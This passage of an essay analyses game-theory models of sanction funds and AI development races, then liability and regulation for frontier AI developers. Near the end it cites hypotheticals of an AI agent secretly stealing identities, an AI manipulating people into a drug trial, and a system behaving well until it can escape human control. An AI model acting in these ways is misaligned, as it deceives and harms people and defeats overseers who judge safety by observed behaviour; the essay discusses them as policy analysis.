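Players who chose the pool paid its fee in only 54 of 1,149 decisions when it did not fine non-payers, and in 3,155 of 3,174 when it did. Because they could have joined a different project, this is better evidence that people will accept an obligation to fund enforcement than the 2012 result is. But peer punishment lasted longer than the model predicted. It declined slowly, and three groups still preferred it at the end even though they could have chosen a pool that fined non-payers.

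Players also gave up less income by choosing the pool than the theory implies. In the groups where the pool fined non-payers, players earned an average of 1.46 units above their allowance in the pool project, close to the maximum of 1.5, and 1.49 in the peer project, well below the maximum of 2. Only 9 percent of decisions in the peer project were to punish, and those who punished earned about one unit less than those who contributed and left punishment to others.

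Zhang and colleagues also checked whether people learn by imitation, as the model assumes. When players changed strategy, they moved to one that was currently earning more about 71 percent of the time. The design encouraged this, since players saw the payoffs of every strategy and had 15 seconds to choose.

### Sharing the cost changes the result

Traulsen and his coauthors deliberately made the pool expensive. If the stable system had also been the most profitable, they could not have told whether people were choosing stability or profit. The loss of earnings is therefore partly a result of the design, and a follow-up by the same laboratory shows how much the pool's cost matters.

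In *Democratic decisions establish stable authorities that overcome the paradox of second-order punishment*, Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues (2014) kept the groups of five, the €0.50 contribution and the multiplier of 3.1. But one payer could now establish the fund, and if more people paid, they split most of its cost. With second-order punishment, a lone payer owed €0.55 and five payers owed €0.15 each. If everyone contributed and paid, each player earned €0.90, compared with €0.55 under the earlier rules.

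This time, second-order punishment raised average earnings from €0.63 to €0.86 per round, and the share of players who contributed rose from 61.4 to 96.5 percent. Unlike in 2012, some groups played with second-order punishment first and others played without it first, so experience with the game is a less likely explanation.

The rounds without second-order punishment also test the mixture of payers and opportunists described in the previous section, because players learned whether a fund existed before deciding whether to contribute. In theory, each player pays into the fund about a quarter of the time, 77 percent contribute, and average earnings are €0.73. Actual contributions and earnings were both lower. A fund can therefore support a good deal of cooperation without fining non-payers, but in this experiment it did much worse than a fund that fined them.

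After trying both rules, the groups chose which one to use for 15 more rounds. Fifteen groups held a single binding vote, and 12 of them voted for second-order punishment. In the other ten groups, each player chose a rule every round and interacted only with those who chose the same one. At first, most players in eight of these groups chose the rule without second-order punishment, although all ten groups had earned more with it. Questionnaires suggest that many players hoped everyone would play fair without it.

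The groups with a binding vote went on to earn €0.86 per round, compared with €0.64 for those with free movement. Hilbe and colleagues suggest that a binding vote makes people think about the long run and lets them accept a restriction knowing that it will also apply to everyone else. The experiment can't separate these two explanations, because the vote was both permanent and collective.

Up-front cost also affects how people vote between the two systems. In *State or nature?*, Kamei, Putterman and Tyran let groups vote between peer sanctions and a formal scheme whose terms they could set themselves. The formal scheme was popular and efficient when it was free to set up, but peer sanctions were more popular and more efficient when it carried an up-front cost. According to Zhang and colleagues, these formal schemes did not fine people who failed to support them.

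People will sometimes volunteer to help set up a sanction scheme if doing so takes little effort. In *Civic Engagement as a Second-Order Public Good* (Kamei, Putterman and Tyran, 2019), each round began with a choice between solving puzzles for private gain and solving "political" puzzles that helped to create a sanction scheme for everyone. Although a selfish player would never solve the political ones, participation stayed high when the effort was small relative to the benefits of the public good, and it rose further when players could comment on one another's efforts in small groups.

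### When the fund can run out

In the experiments above, the fund could fine every offender in full, however many there were. Ozono, Kamijo and Shimizu (2017), in *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders*, gave the fund a limited budget and asked whom it should punish first. Groups of four students played 15 rounds. Each student received 20 tokens to keep or contribute to a project that multiplied contributions by 1.6, and another 9 to keep or pay into the fund. The fund took everything from the worst offender, then from the next worst, and so on until its money ran out.

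In the first experiment, with 172 students, removing one token from an offender cost the fund one token. Even if all four members paid in full, the fund had only 36 tokens, while a single free rider might hold 24 or more. The researchers compared four rules:

| Whom the fund punishes | Support for the fund | Contributions to the project |
|---|---|---|
| Free riders only | Low | Low |
| Free riders, then non-payers | Low | Low |
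| Non-payers, then free riders | High | High |
| Non-payers only | High | Low |

When a fund punished free riders before non-payers, it ran out of money before it reached the non-payers. Members learned that they could withhold payment without being punished, and the fund was left with too little money to deter anyone. When it punished non-payers first, members paid, and the fund had enough money to punish free riders as well. In the second experiment, with 116 students, each token in the fund removed three from an offender, and the order no longer mattered. All nine groups whose fund punished free riders before non-payers contributed everything from the fourth round onward.

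Better enforcement did not raise the groups' earnings in either experiment. When money was scarce, the gains from extra cooperation went into the fund, and members kept paying even after everyone was contributing in full. Ozono and colleagues point out that a self-interested ruler who could keep the surplus might choose to punish only non-payers, a rule under which the fund collected plenty of money but produced little cooperation.

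### Errors, scale and small losses

The main pool experiments assume perfect detection, with software that identifies who contributed and fines the right people every time. *Information-sensitive Leviathans* (Nicklisch, Grechenig and Thöni, 2015) relaxed this assumption in groups of ten players and one authority, a player whom the experimenters picked at random. Players chose between punishment by the authority, peer punishment and no punishment. Reports of what each person had contributed were correct 100, 90 or 50 percent of the time, depending on the version.

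In theory, everyone should have chosen the authority unless the reports were very unreliable. In the experiment, the authority did no better than peer punishment when reports were perfect and became popular only when they contained errors. Even then, most players chose an authority only if it punished cooperative players less often than peers did. The experiment tested central control but not advance funding, because players got back any money the authority did not spend. The results suggest that poor information can favor a central enforcer, provided that the enforcer avoids punishing people who cooperate.

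Peer punishment may also be a less efficient alternative than the 2010 model implies. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 7,100 people in 360 versions of the game, with groups of 2 to 20. In the main set of experiments, the option to punish raised average contributions from 73 to 80 percent of what players had. But it reduced efficiency from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 is what players earn with no cooperation and 1 is what they earn with full cooperation. The effect on efficiency ranged from a 44 percent drop to a 43 percent rise, depending on the version.

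Whether players could communicate was the best predictor of the effect. None of the experiments described here tested pool punishment across so many conditions. Each used only one or two sets of costs and fines, and most had about ten groups per condition, so their exact percentages are a poor guide to other settings. The experiments by Zhang and colleagues and by Hilbe and colleagues also did not allow communication between players, bribery or retaliation.

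The stakes were small, and Hilbe and colleagues gave everyone enough starting money to pay any fines and avoid finishing with a loss. Players could also reverse a mistake in the next round, which followed within minutes. In the groups with free movement, the share of players choosing second-order punishment rose from about 20 percent in the first five rounds to 55 percent in the last five. Those players could learn from bad outcomes because each one cost them only a little money.

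## Whether the game theory applies to AI developers

As in the pool models, a shared fund for AI oversight needs a sanction against developers that refuse to pay for it. Other results from those models apply poorly to AI because the models assume many equal players who bear all the harm themselves and learn from repeated failures. In later models built specifically for AI, the effect of a sanction depends on how risky development is, whom the sanction targets and who can see a violation.

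### From the pool to the industry

| Pool model | AI industry |
|---|---|
| Contribution to the project | Safety work, such as testing, security or holding back a release |
| Defector | A developer that skimps on safety |
| Second-order free rider | A developer that acts safely but will not fund or submit to shared oversight |
| Pool punisher | A developer that acts safely and helps pay for the inspectors |
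| Non-participant | A company that stays out of frontier development |
| Second-order punishment | Exclusion from the market for refusing to pay or to admit inspectors |

The last row is the most convincing match. A regulator can spot a refusal to pay or admit inspectors far more easily than careless safety work, and losing the market would cost a developer far more than the fee. So a fund could collect from every developer and still deter little carelessness, as happened in the experiment by Ozono and colleagues when the fund punished only non-payers.

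The number of players fits less well, because only a handful of companies train frontier models. Unlike the 2010 model's hundred imitators, these companies plan ahead and watch one another, so long-run shares that emerge over thousands of imitations mean little for them. A few refusals can also make a small pool collapse. Suppose an industry consists of five developers with the 2010 model's payoffs. Skimping on both safety and the fee saves 1.7, and each payer adds 0.7 to the fine, so paying is worthwhile only if at least three others pay. If three developers refuse, each faces a fine of only 1.4, and the two that still pay would do better to stop.

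Developers also differ in size. A flat fee that covers the cost of inspecting the largest company could drive out the smallest. Fees proportional to revenue avoid that but make the pool depend on one or two large members.

People outside the industry bear much of the possible harm, and they cannot opt out. In the 2010 model, players can escape universal defection by staying out of the game, but a company that quits frontier AI remains exposed to its rivals' disasters. Each player's payoff is 0.7 lower with the pool than with peer punishment. If the pool spares outsiders an expected loss of more than 0.7 per developer, society is better off with it, even though every developer is worse off and would have no reason to choose it.

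In the 2010 model, cooperation breaks down before a pool forms, and the players have to survive the breakdown. In *The Two Genie Game*, Lewis-Sandy (2026) argues that governance by feedback comes too late when harm is irreversible. If an AI disaster could cause irreversible harm, someone would have to set up the pool deliberately beforehand.

Detection is another weak point, because the pool in the 2010 model fines every defector. If inspectors catch fewer than about 61 percent of defectors, deterrence fails, and the same threshold applies to a pool with limited reach. A heavier sanction can make up for a lower detection rate. If exclusion from the market cost a violator ten times what it saved by defecting, a 10 percent chance of detection would be enough.

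Finally, a government, unlike the players in the game, can make every developer in its territory pay into the pool from the first day, so contributions don't have to spread from a few volunteers. This largely solves the second-order free-rider problem among domestic companies, but it doesn't cover foreign developers or explain why the regulator would keep spending money on enforcement.

### A race between safe and unsafe development

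AI developers also compete for a prize, which the public goods game leaves out. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, contrast this competition with climate change, where all parties share one collective risk. They add that many of the most severe AI risks may fall first on the developers and their immediate users. This is plausible when a product fails, but less so when a model helps someone build a weapon.

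*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) provides the basic race model. Two developers compete for a prize B, such as dominance of a market. Safe development costs a little extra and takes W rounds. Unsafe development is s times as fast, so it takes W/s rounds. The first developer to finish wins the prize, and if they finish together, they split it. A developer that always acts unsafely suffers a disaster with probability p_r, in which case it loses everything it has earned.

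Payoffs in the model are per round. In a short race, the prize is much larger than any income earned along the way, so the table omits that income. The example uses B = 10,000, W = 100, s = 1.5 and p_r = 0.6.

| Own choice | Rival's choice | Payoff per round | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | B/2W | 50 |
| Unsafe | Safe | (1 − p_r)sB/W | 60 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | (1 − p_r)sB/2W | 30 |

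Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones when B/2W > (1 − p_r)sB/2W. Dividing both sides by B/2W gives 1 > (1 − p_r)s, which simplifies to p_r > 1 − 1/s.

A different condition applies when developers imitate one another. In a large population, safe development is more likely than unsafe development to take over if it earns more when half the developers are safe and half are not. A safe developer then meets each type equally often, so the condition is B/2W + 0 > (1 − p_r)(sB/W + sB/2W). The right-hand side equals (1 − p_r) × 3sB/2W, so the condition simplifies to p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

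Between the two thresholds, where 1 − 1/s < p_r < 1 − 1/(3s), unsafe development spreads even though both developers would be better off if both were safe. Han and colleagues call this the dilemma zone. When s = 1.5, it covers values of p_r from about 0.33 to 0.78. Above the zone, the risk is high enough to make developers careful without regulation. Below it, developers choose unsafe development, which also earns them the most.

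The dilemma zone contains two problems. When p_r is below 1 − 1/(2s), or about 0.67 here, a developer gains by cutting corners even if its rival is safe. Between 0.67 and 0.78, it prefers to stay safe if it can count on its rival to do the same, so credible information about the rival might be enough to keep both safe without any sanction.

Ordinary fines do little to deter unsafe development in a short race. The model includes a chance that unsafe development is discovered in any given round, in which case the developer loses that round's income. The results for short races stay the same even if the developer also loses its income in every later round, because it can still win the prize. To work, a sanction has to slow the developer down or keep it from the prize. Excluding it from the market would keep it from the prize.

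### Sanctions for everyone or only for broken promises

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds sanctions that slow developers down. A safe developer can slow an unsafe rival, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to share knowledge with it, but this also slows the safe developer somewhat. If the sanction brings both to a halt, safe development prevails throughout the dilemma zone.

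The same sanction does harm below the zone. At p_r = 0.2, two unsafe developers in the example earn 60 each and two safe ones earn 50 each, so forcing both to be safe lowers each one's payoff by 10. The paper calls punishment "a double-edged sword" for this reason. In its model, rewards that speed up safe developers avoid the problem. A regulator using punishment would need to know both the risk and the speed advantage, neither of which it knows early in a technology's development.

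Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, propose a way around this. Before the race, each developer can offer to commit to safety, and the commitment takes effect only if both agree. Developers who break it face a sanction, while those who never committed can take risks freely. There are five strategies:

- Commit, act safely and punish a partner who cheats. Without an agreement, act unsafely.
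- Commit and act safely, but leave punishment to others. Without an agreement, act unsafely.
- Commit and then cheat.
- Refuse to commit, but act safely anyway.
- Refuse to commit and act unsafely.

The second strategy is the second-order free rider in the race model. Below the dilemma zone, developers who openly refuse to commit and take risks dominate, which is best for developers as a group. In the lower part of the zone, developers who commit and punish take over. Higher up, developers who act safely without committing prevail.

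Commitments work in the dilemma zone because they stop unsafe developers from exploiting safe ones. With p_r = 0.6, a developer that refuses to commit meets a rival that also acts unsafely, and each earns 30. Two committed developers earn 50 each, less any cost of committing. A cheat could still exploit its partner, so the sanction has to change who wins the race. The speeds after a violation show when it does:

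| Who punishes | Honest developer's speed | Cheat's speed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 | 1.5 |
| Partner, at low cost | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Partner, at high cost | 0 | 0.5 |
| Institution, strong sanction | 1 | 0.5 |
| Institution, weak sanction | 1 | 1 |

When punishing greatly slows the punisher, a partner who punishes loses the race to the cheat, and some cheats survive in the simulations. An outside institution avoids this problem because the honest developer loses no speed. Overall, Han and colleagues find similar outcomes under peer and institutional enforcement, though the weaker institutional sanction achieves less in the dilemma zone. Without commitments, both kinds of enforcement also suppress risk-taking below the zone.

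This comparison is biased toward the institution because peer punishers slow themselves down when they punish others, while the institution operates at no cost. Nobody has to fund it, so the second-order free-rider problem can't arise. The paper leaves the institution's costs to future work. The model therefore supports limiting sanctions to developers who made a promise, but it can't show whether a standing inspectorate is worth its cost.

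The mechanism also depends on the threat that a committed developer will abandon safety if its rival refuses to sign. According to a footnote, results are similar when committed developers stay safe regardless, but the captions of the supporting figures describe a different variation. On the payoffs above, a developer that stayed safe against an unsafe refuser would earn 0 while the refuser earned 60, so the threat probably matters. If the agreement fails, the threat leaves outsiders facing two unsafe developers instead of one.

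### How far the dilemma zone moves

The parameters in these models were chosen, and nobody has measured s or p_r for a real AI company. The existence of a dilemma zone is more robust than its exact boundaries. The table shows boundaries recalculated from the model's payoffs, and its last two rows include changes that are not in the original model.

| Version of a short race | Dilemma zone |
|---|---|
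| Two developers, s = 1.5 | 0.33 to 0.78 |
| Two developers, s = 3 | 0.67 to 0.89 |
| Five developers, s = 1.5 | 0.33 to 0.94 |
| Two developers, s = 1.5, payoffs counted per race instead of per round | 0 to 0.67 |
| Two developers, s = 1.5, disaster also costs outsiders nine times the prize | 0.03 to 0.78 |

More competitors widen the zone, since a single unsafe developer can beat all the safe ones. In the 2019 paper, too, the range where developers are careful without being prompted disappears as their number grows. That paper's results for short races also hold when a disaster hurts all the participants instead of only the unsafe one. The 2021 results on commitments hold whether developers imitate success more strongly or more weakly.

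The warning against sanctioning low-risk development is less robust because it depends on counting speed as a benefit in itself, since a developer that finishes sooner earns more per round. If only the total prize matters, any chance of disaster, however small, makes unsafe development collectively worse than safe development.

These models also count only the developers' welfare, because they define "social welfare" as the players' average payoff. Suppose each disaster also causes outsiders a loss of h times the prize. The lower boundary becomes (1 − 1/s)/(1 + h), which is about 0.03 for h = 9 and s = 1.5. The upper boundary does not change, because developers don't bear the extra loss. For AI systems that could cause very large harm to outsiders, the case for sanctions therefore begins at a much lower risk than the original model implies.

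Some of the conclusions reverse when the race is long. Developers then depend on the income they earn along the way, and safe strategies usually win. Han and colleagues find that under some of these conditions developers are too cautious and less monitoring would raise welfare, but this finding also leaves out harm to outsiders.

### Two companies that plan ahead

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) drops the assumption that developers learn by imitation. Its model has two profit-maximizing companies that each choose how fast to develop, from a full pause to maximum speed. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate g, expressed as a fraction of maximum speed. Whenever the leading company's capabilities exceed what is safe, both companies risk a disaster that ends their profits forever. This model is closer to frontier AI than the pool model is in that its players are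 few and farsighted and the disaster can happen only once.

When risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning that neither company would gain by changing its strategy alone. When risk is high, the only equilibrium is pacing, in which the leading company sometimes pauses to let safety catch up. When risk is intermediate, both are equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do.

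Two companies that start level at the edge of safety would rather pace together than race together when the effective risk of disaster exceeds (1 − g)(α − β). Here α is the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profits, β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and g is the speed at which safety advances, as a fraction of the maximum speed of development. If profits grow by 10 percent a year when both companies race, and safety advances at half the maximum speed, the threshold is a risk of 5 percent a year. Faster profit growth raises the threshold. Even above it, the two companies may still end up racing, because pausing alone can leave a company worse off.

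Some companies may therefore restrain themselves without a pool, but they would do so to protect their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies also took account of losses to society. Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain, because a company that can hide new capabilities until it deploys them has more reason to break the pace: it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Inspectors who report on internal capabilities could help even if they had no power to fine anyone.

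The two-company setting probably favors restraint. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry among more companies shifts its resources toward speed. The paper's own model, one of several other recent race models, separates three reasons to race: impatience, the share of the risk that falls on others, and the contest for the prize.

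### Weak rules that lower safety

Frontier developers sell their models to other businesses, which adapt them for uses such as medical advice. A rule can apply to either party. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a weak rule aimed only at the business that adapts the model can make the final product less safe.

In their simplest model, the general-purpose developer first brings the technology to some level of safety, and the specialist can then raise it further. Safer products bring in more revenue, which the two share. Each one's cost is the square of its improvement, so doubling an improvement quadruples its cost. The table shows their example for an equal split of the revenue.

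| | No rule | Specialist must reach 0.49 | Developer must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety after the developer's work | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Final safety | 0.50 | 0.49 | 1 |
| Developer's profit | 0.1875 | 0.245 | 0.25 |
| Specialist's profit | 0.1875 | 0.0049 | 0.25 |

The product already exceeds 0.49 without the rule in the middle column, but adding the rule shifts all the safety work to the specialist, which is the smaller company. The developer knows the specialist will have to reach 0.49 whatever happens, so the developer does no safety work. The specialist makes almost no profit, and final safety falls slightly.

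In the right-hand column, rules for both parties double safety and raise both companies' profits. The companies could not reach this result through a promise alone, because once the developer had reached 0.5, the specialist would earn 0.3125 by stopping at 0.75 but only 0.25 by going on to 1. The rules make the promise credible, which gives companies a reason to ask for regulation.

Laufer and colleagues prove that, with these cost curves, some weak rule on the specialist backfires under any revenue split that gives both companies a share. Backfiring also appears in their 49,686 numerical games that treat safety and performance separately. It cannot occur in the simple model if the standard is at or above the safety level the companies would reach without a rule. The result is therefore an argument against low standards for the specialist, but not against regulation in general.

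All of this assumes that customers pay for safety and that the regulator detects every breach. Harm to people who never buy the product would weaken the link between safety and revenue. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies a similar supply chain with several competing specialists. Competition generally makes the specialists invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profit, but the developer upstream may invest too little because others capture part of the benefit. Both papers suggest that any shared oversight should include the frontier developer as well as the companies that use its models.

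### Users, news media and regulators

Customers can also punish unsafe developers by leaving. In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) model users who deal with a developer repeatedly and can pay to check whether its product is safe. They define trust as checking less often. In their summary, safe and widely used AI emerges when penalties exceed the extra cost of safety and users can still afford to check occasionally.

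One of their simulations suggests that cheap checking can make developers safe even when the penalty is weak. The simulation runs for ten rounds. Each sale earns the developer 4, safety costs 0.5 and the penalty for an unsafe product is 0.1. When checking is cheap, developers become fully safe. A vigilant user leaves after one bad experience, so an unsafe developer earns 3.9 from that user while a safe one earns 35. When a check costs 0.5, safety rises and falls in cycles as users check less and developers respond by being less safe. At a cost of 1, users stop checking, developers stop being safe and adoption collapses.

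News coverage can make checking easier. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) models how bad publicity damages developers' reputations. Coverage can make developers safer, but not if it is too unreliable, if users find it too burdensome to follow, or if safety costs too much. Both models deal with harm that users suffer and can notice. Customers who are happy with a product have less reason to leave when the people it endangers are strangers, so we can learn little about catastrophic misuse from these results.

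A regulator needs a reason to act, too. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) uses a game in which the regulator earns 4 when users adopt AI, for example through taxes on sales, and pays 0.5 to enforce the rules. If users adopt AI regardless and developers are safe, the regulator gets 3.5 if it enforces the rules and 4 if it doesn't. A bonus for catching violators doesn't help, since there are none to catch. If users adopt AI only when they know that the regulator enforces the rules, it gets 3.5 by enforcing them and nothing otherwise. But if enforcement costs 5, the regulator would lose 1 by enforcing the rules, so it has no reason to do so even then. Advance funding would address this lack of incentive if it paid for inspectors whether or not they found violations.

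Buscemi and colleagues had language models play the user, developer and regulator. In single-round games, agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4o became more trusting and compliant when users could condition their trust on the regulator's record. Agents based on Mistral Large instead moved toward distrust and unsafe development. Both models are now old, but their results conflict on such a basic point that neither result can guide policy.

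### Language models and people in the race game

In a more recent test, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play a version of the race with two to five developers. Safe development advances a player by 1 step per round and unsafe development by 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds and nine on average, and the leader wins a prize of 100. The winner may then lose everything, with a probability that rises with its share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

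The researchers first checked whether the models understood the game. Some recalled the rules well but were poor at tracking the state of the race or calculating expected payoffs. Rewording the task or supplying correct arithmetic could change their later choices, though the rules stayed the same. Adding competitors had no consistent effect across models, so the simulations neither confirm nor refute the prediction that more developers mean more unsafe development.

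There is little evidence from human players. Pham and colleagues compare their results with a two-player experiment by Domingos and Han. In theory, the most common strategy is to start unsafe and then copy the opponent when the maximum risk is 60 percent, and to start safe and then copy when it is 90 percent. The experiment's planned comparison found no clear difference in people's behavior between these two levels. Exploratory analysis linked unsafe choices to the opponent's last move, to whether the player was ahead or behind, and to the player's own first move. If developers behave similarly, what they can see of their rivals early in a race may influence them more than the exact level of risk.

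## Liability and penalties after harm

The threat of damages gives an AI developer a reason to prevent harm that it could afford to pay for, if victims can trace the harm to the developer. The threat is much weaker for a disaster that would bankrupt the company. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, wants courts to deter such disasters by making developers pay for near misses. Several economists instead combine liability with rules that apply before any harm occurs.

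### How damages induce care

A company can compare the cost of a precaution with how much it reduces the expected penalty, which is the probability of having to pay multiplied by the amount. Suppose a developer has a 2 percent chance each year of causing harm for which it would owe $1 billion. Its expected penalty is $20 million a year. A safeguard that halves the risk cuts that by $10 million a year, so it is worth buying if it costs less than $10 million a year.

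*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) models a company that spends x on care, leaving a probability p(x) of an accident that causes harm h. The best level of care for society minimizes x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. Under strict liability, the company pays for both, so it chooses that level. Under negligence, it pays damages only if its care fell below a standard set by the court. If the court sets the standard at the best level, meeting it costs the company less than risking damages, so the company again chooses that level. But the court then has to work out the best level of care, while under strict liability it only has to measure the harm.

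Under a negligence rule, a company that has met the standard of care owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it ignores them when deciding how much of the activity to undertake. Suppose a developer has taken every precaution a court would demand, but releasing a model would still cause expected harm of $5 million and bring in only $3 million. The developer would release the model under negligence but not under strict liability. Shavell notes that the same problem affects anything courts find hard to include in the standard of care, such as research and development. For a frontier developer, that could include the decision whether to train a more capable model.

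A company's expected penalty shrinks if it may escape responsibility. If courts make it pay in only a fraction q of cases, damages for a harm of h must rise to h/q to preserve its incentive. A company that pays for one harm in four should owe $400 million for a harm of $100 million. Likewise, if California or New York catches one violation in ten, the maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation amounts to an expected penalty of $100,000.

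### Four considerations

Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (working paper 1983, journal version 1984) compares liability and regulation on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether the injurer may escape suit, and what each system costs to run.

Liability leaves safety decisions to the company, which is an advantage when the company understands the risk better than a regulator would. Frontier developers know more than any outside agency about their training methods, safeguards and unreleased test results. But even they may not know enough to judge the risk, because researchers can't yet reliably predict what a new model will do. An agency that can demand information from every developer may notice patterns that no single company can see. On balance, these differences in knowledge favor liability, but less clearly than they would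 for a mature technology.

The second point favors regulation for the most serious risks. Shavell's later article describes the judgment-proof problem, in which a company that cannot pay for all the harm it may cause has too little reason to reduce the risk and too much reason to engage in the activity. A frontier developer could probably pay for a defamatory answer or a leaked customer file, but not for an epidemic.

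Another serious concern is that companies may not be sued for harm they cause. Liability works best when victims know who hurt them, but a hospital attacked with malicious software may never learn that an AI model helped write it. Even victims who know may each lose too little to justify a lawsuit. For example, if a $1 precaution would prevent an otherwise certain loss of $100, but suing costs $150, the victim won't sue. Liability then gives the company no reason to take the precaution.

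Liability usually costs less to run than regulation. In *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, Shavell (2012) attributes this to the fact that officials ordinarily check compliance with regulations whether or not harm occurs. Lawsuits are expensive once they begin, however. Shavell's 2008 article cites estimates that administrative costs are a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive.

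For frontier AI, liability's cost advantage over regulation may be small. Suppose a developer has a 0.2 percent chance each year of causing a disaster for which it would pay victims $50 billion. Its expected payments are $100 million a year. If each dollar paid to victims requires a dollar of legal costs, the expected cost of litigation is another $100 million a year, enough to fund a sizable inspectorate. The true figure may be lower, since one enormous case would probably cost less per dollar paid than thousands of small ones. But inspection costs would also be limited, because a regulator would have only a handful of developers to inspect.

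Shavell concludes that current law is broadly sensible in using liability for ordinary accidents and regulation for activities that seriously endanger health or the environment. Frontier AI poses both kinds of risk. The four points favor liability when a faulty product costs an identifiable customer money, and regulation when a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

### A company that cannot pay

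To see how much the judgment-proof problem can matter, suppose a developer with assets of $50 billion could cause a disaster costing $500 billion. By spending $200 million a year on a precaution, the developer could cut the annual probability of the disaster from 0.2 percent to 0.1 percent.

The precaution costs $200 million and saves society 0.1 percent of $500 billion, or $500 million a year, so it is well worth taking. But the company can lose only its $50 billion, so the precaution saves the company only 0.1 percent of that, or $50 million. The company therefore declines to take it.

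| Assets at stake | Chance that a court makes it pay | Company's annual saving | Does it spend $200 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 100% | $50 million | No |
| $200 billion | 100% | $200 million | Indifferent |
| $500 billion | 100% | $500 million | Yes |
| $500 billion | 30% | $150 million | No |

Higher damages would not change the decision in the first row, since the company already expects to lose everything. They would not solve the problem in the last row either, because making up for a 30 percent chance of payment would require damages of about $1.7 trillion, more than three times what the company has.

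The assets that matter here include the value of the company's future profits, because shareholders lose those too if it fails. A developer that investors value at $200 billion may therefore have much more to lose than its cash, although victims could recover only what a buyer would pay for what was left of the company.

A company's limited assets also distort its choice between precautions. An emergency shutdown system might do nothing to prevent a disaster but reduce its cost from $500 billion to $100 billion. If the annual risk of disaster is 0.2 percent, the system would be worth $800 million a year to society but nothing to the company, because it would go bankrupt either way.

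A charge based on expected harm would avoid the problem, much as Shavell's fine on a dangerous act deters people who could not pay for the harm itself. At a risk of 0.2 percent, the company would owe $1 billion a year. The precaution would reduce that to $500 million, so the company would spend the $200 million. Risk-based insurance premiums have the same effect up to the policy limit. But both require someone to estimate the risk before anything has gone wrong, which liability does not.

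### The case for AI liability

Weil (2025) argues in *The Case for AI Liability* that this last feature makes liability especially suitable for AI. Experts disagree about whether advanced AI poses an imminent threat to human survival or hardly any threat. A legislature that writes strict safety rules, like an approval agency, has to take a side in advance. Under liability, developers pay only if harm happens, and in proportion to that harm.

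Weil also argues that liability makes use of the developer's knowledge. A list of requirements gives a company little reason to do more than the list demands, but a company that pays for all the harm it causes has a reason to look for risks that no regulator has thought of, and to keep looking after release. It can choose among changing the model's design, doing more research, testing for longer and delaying the launch.

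The third argument concerns bystanders, who cannot punish a developer by taking their business elsewhere. Damages make the developer take their losses into account.

These arguments support strict liability more than negligence. In Weil's example, a court hearing a case against an SUV driver asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a smaller car would have done. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way, asking whether the developer used established safety techniques rather than whether it should have built the system at all. If those techniques are inadequate, a developer could follow them all and owe nothing for a disaster.

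Weil's earlier essay *Your AI Breaks It?* proposes that courts treat frontier AI development as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Strict liability already applies to such activities. Weil also helped design a narrower rule, Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358. Suppose a user asks an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent secretly steals people's identities. Under the bill, the original developer would be liable if the victims showed that the conduct would be wrongful if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended it or could have foreseen it.

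Neither rule solves the judgment-proof problem, so Weil also proposes punitive damages for near misses. Suppose an AI system running a drug trial has trouble finding volunteers, so it manipulates people into joining, and some suffer severe side effects. The victims can sue for their injuries, but the incident also shows that the developer released a system that deceives people to reach its goals. In other circumstances, such a system might have caused a catastrophe, and Weil would have the court add damages for that risk.

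The proposal can work in the $500 billion example. The company's assets leave $450 billion of the harm uncovered. If near misses are ten times as common as disasters, their probability is 2 percent a year, and each should carry punitive damages of $45 billion. A precaution that halves both risks then saves the company 1 percent of $45 billion, or $450 million a year, on top of the original $50 million. The total of $500 million equals society's gain, so the company takes the precaution.

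The result depends on how often near misses happen. If there were only five for every disaster, the damages for each would need to be $90 billion, which the company could not pay. Weil says that with 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount, but with ten they are unlikely to deter the most extreme risks. Weil accepts that if near misses are rare, the law may need to require approval before release instead.

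### What courts would have to know

The near-miss proposal weakens Weil's first argument. To set punitive damages, a court has to estimate the probability and size of a catastrophe that did not happen, which is what experts disagree about. Weil acknowledges that courts would need better methods for this and asks safety researchers to develop them. Courts can compensate people for actual injuries without agreement about risk, but they need that agreement to set damages for disasters that have not occurred.

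Near misses may also be a poor guide to the worst risks. Weil observes that a system more aware of its situation might behave well until it had a chance to escape human control. In the example above, the company would save $450 million a year by halving its near misses, even if the risk of disaster stayed the same. Punitive damages could thus reward a developer for training away visible misbehavior while a hidden problem remained. To prevent this, a court would have to distinguish a safer system from one that merely had fewer near misses.

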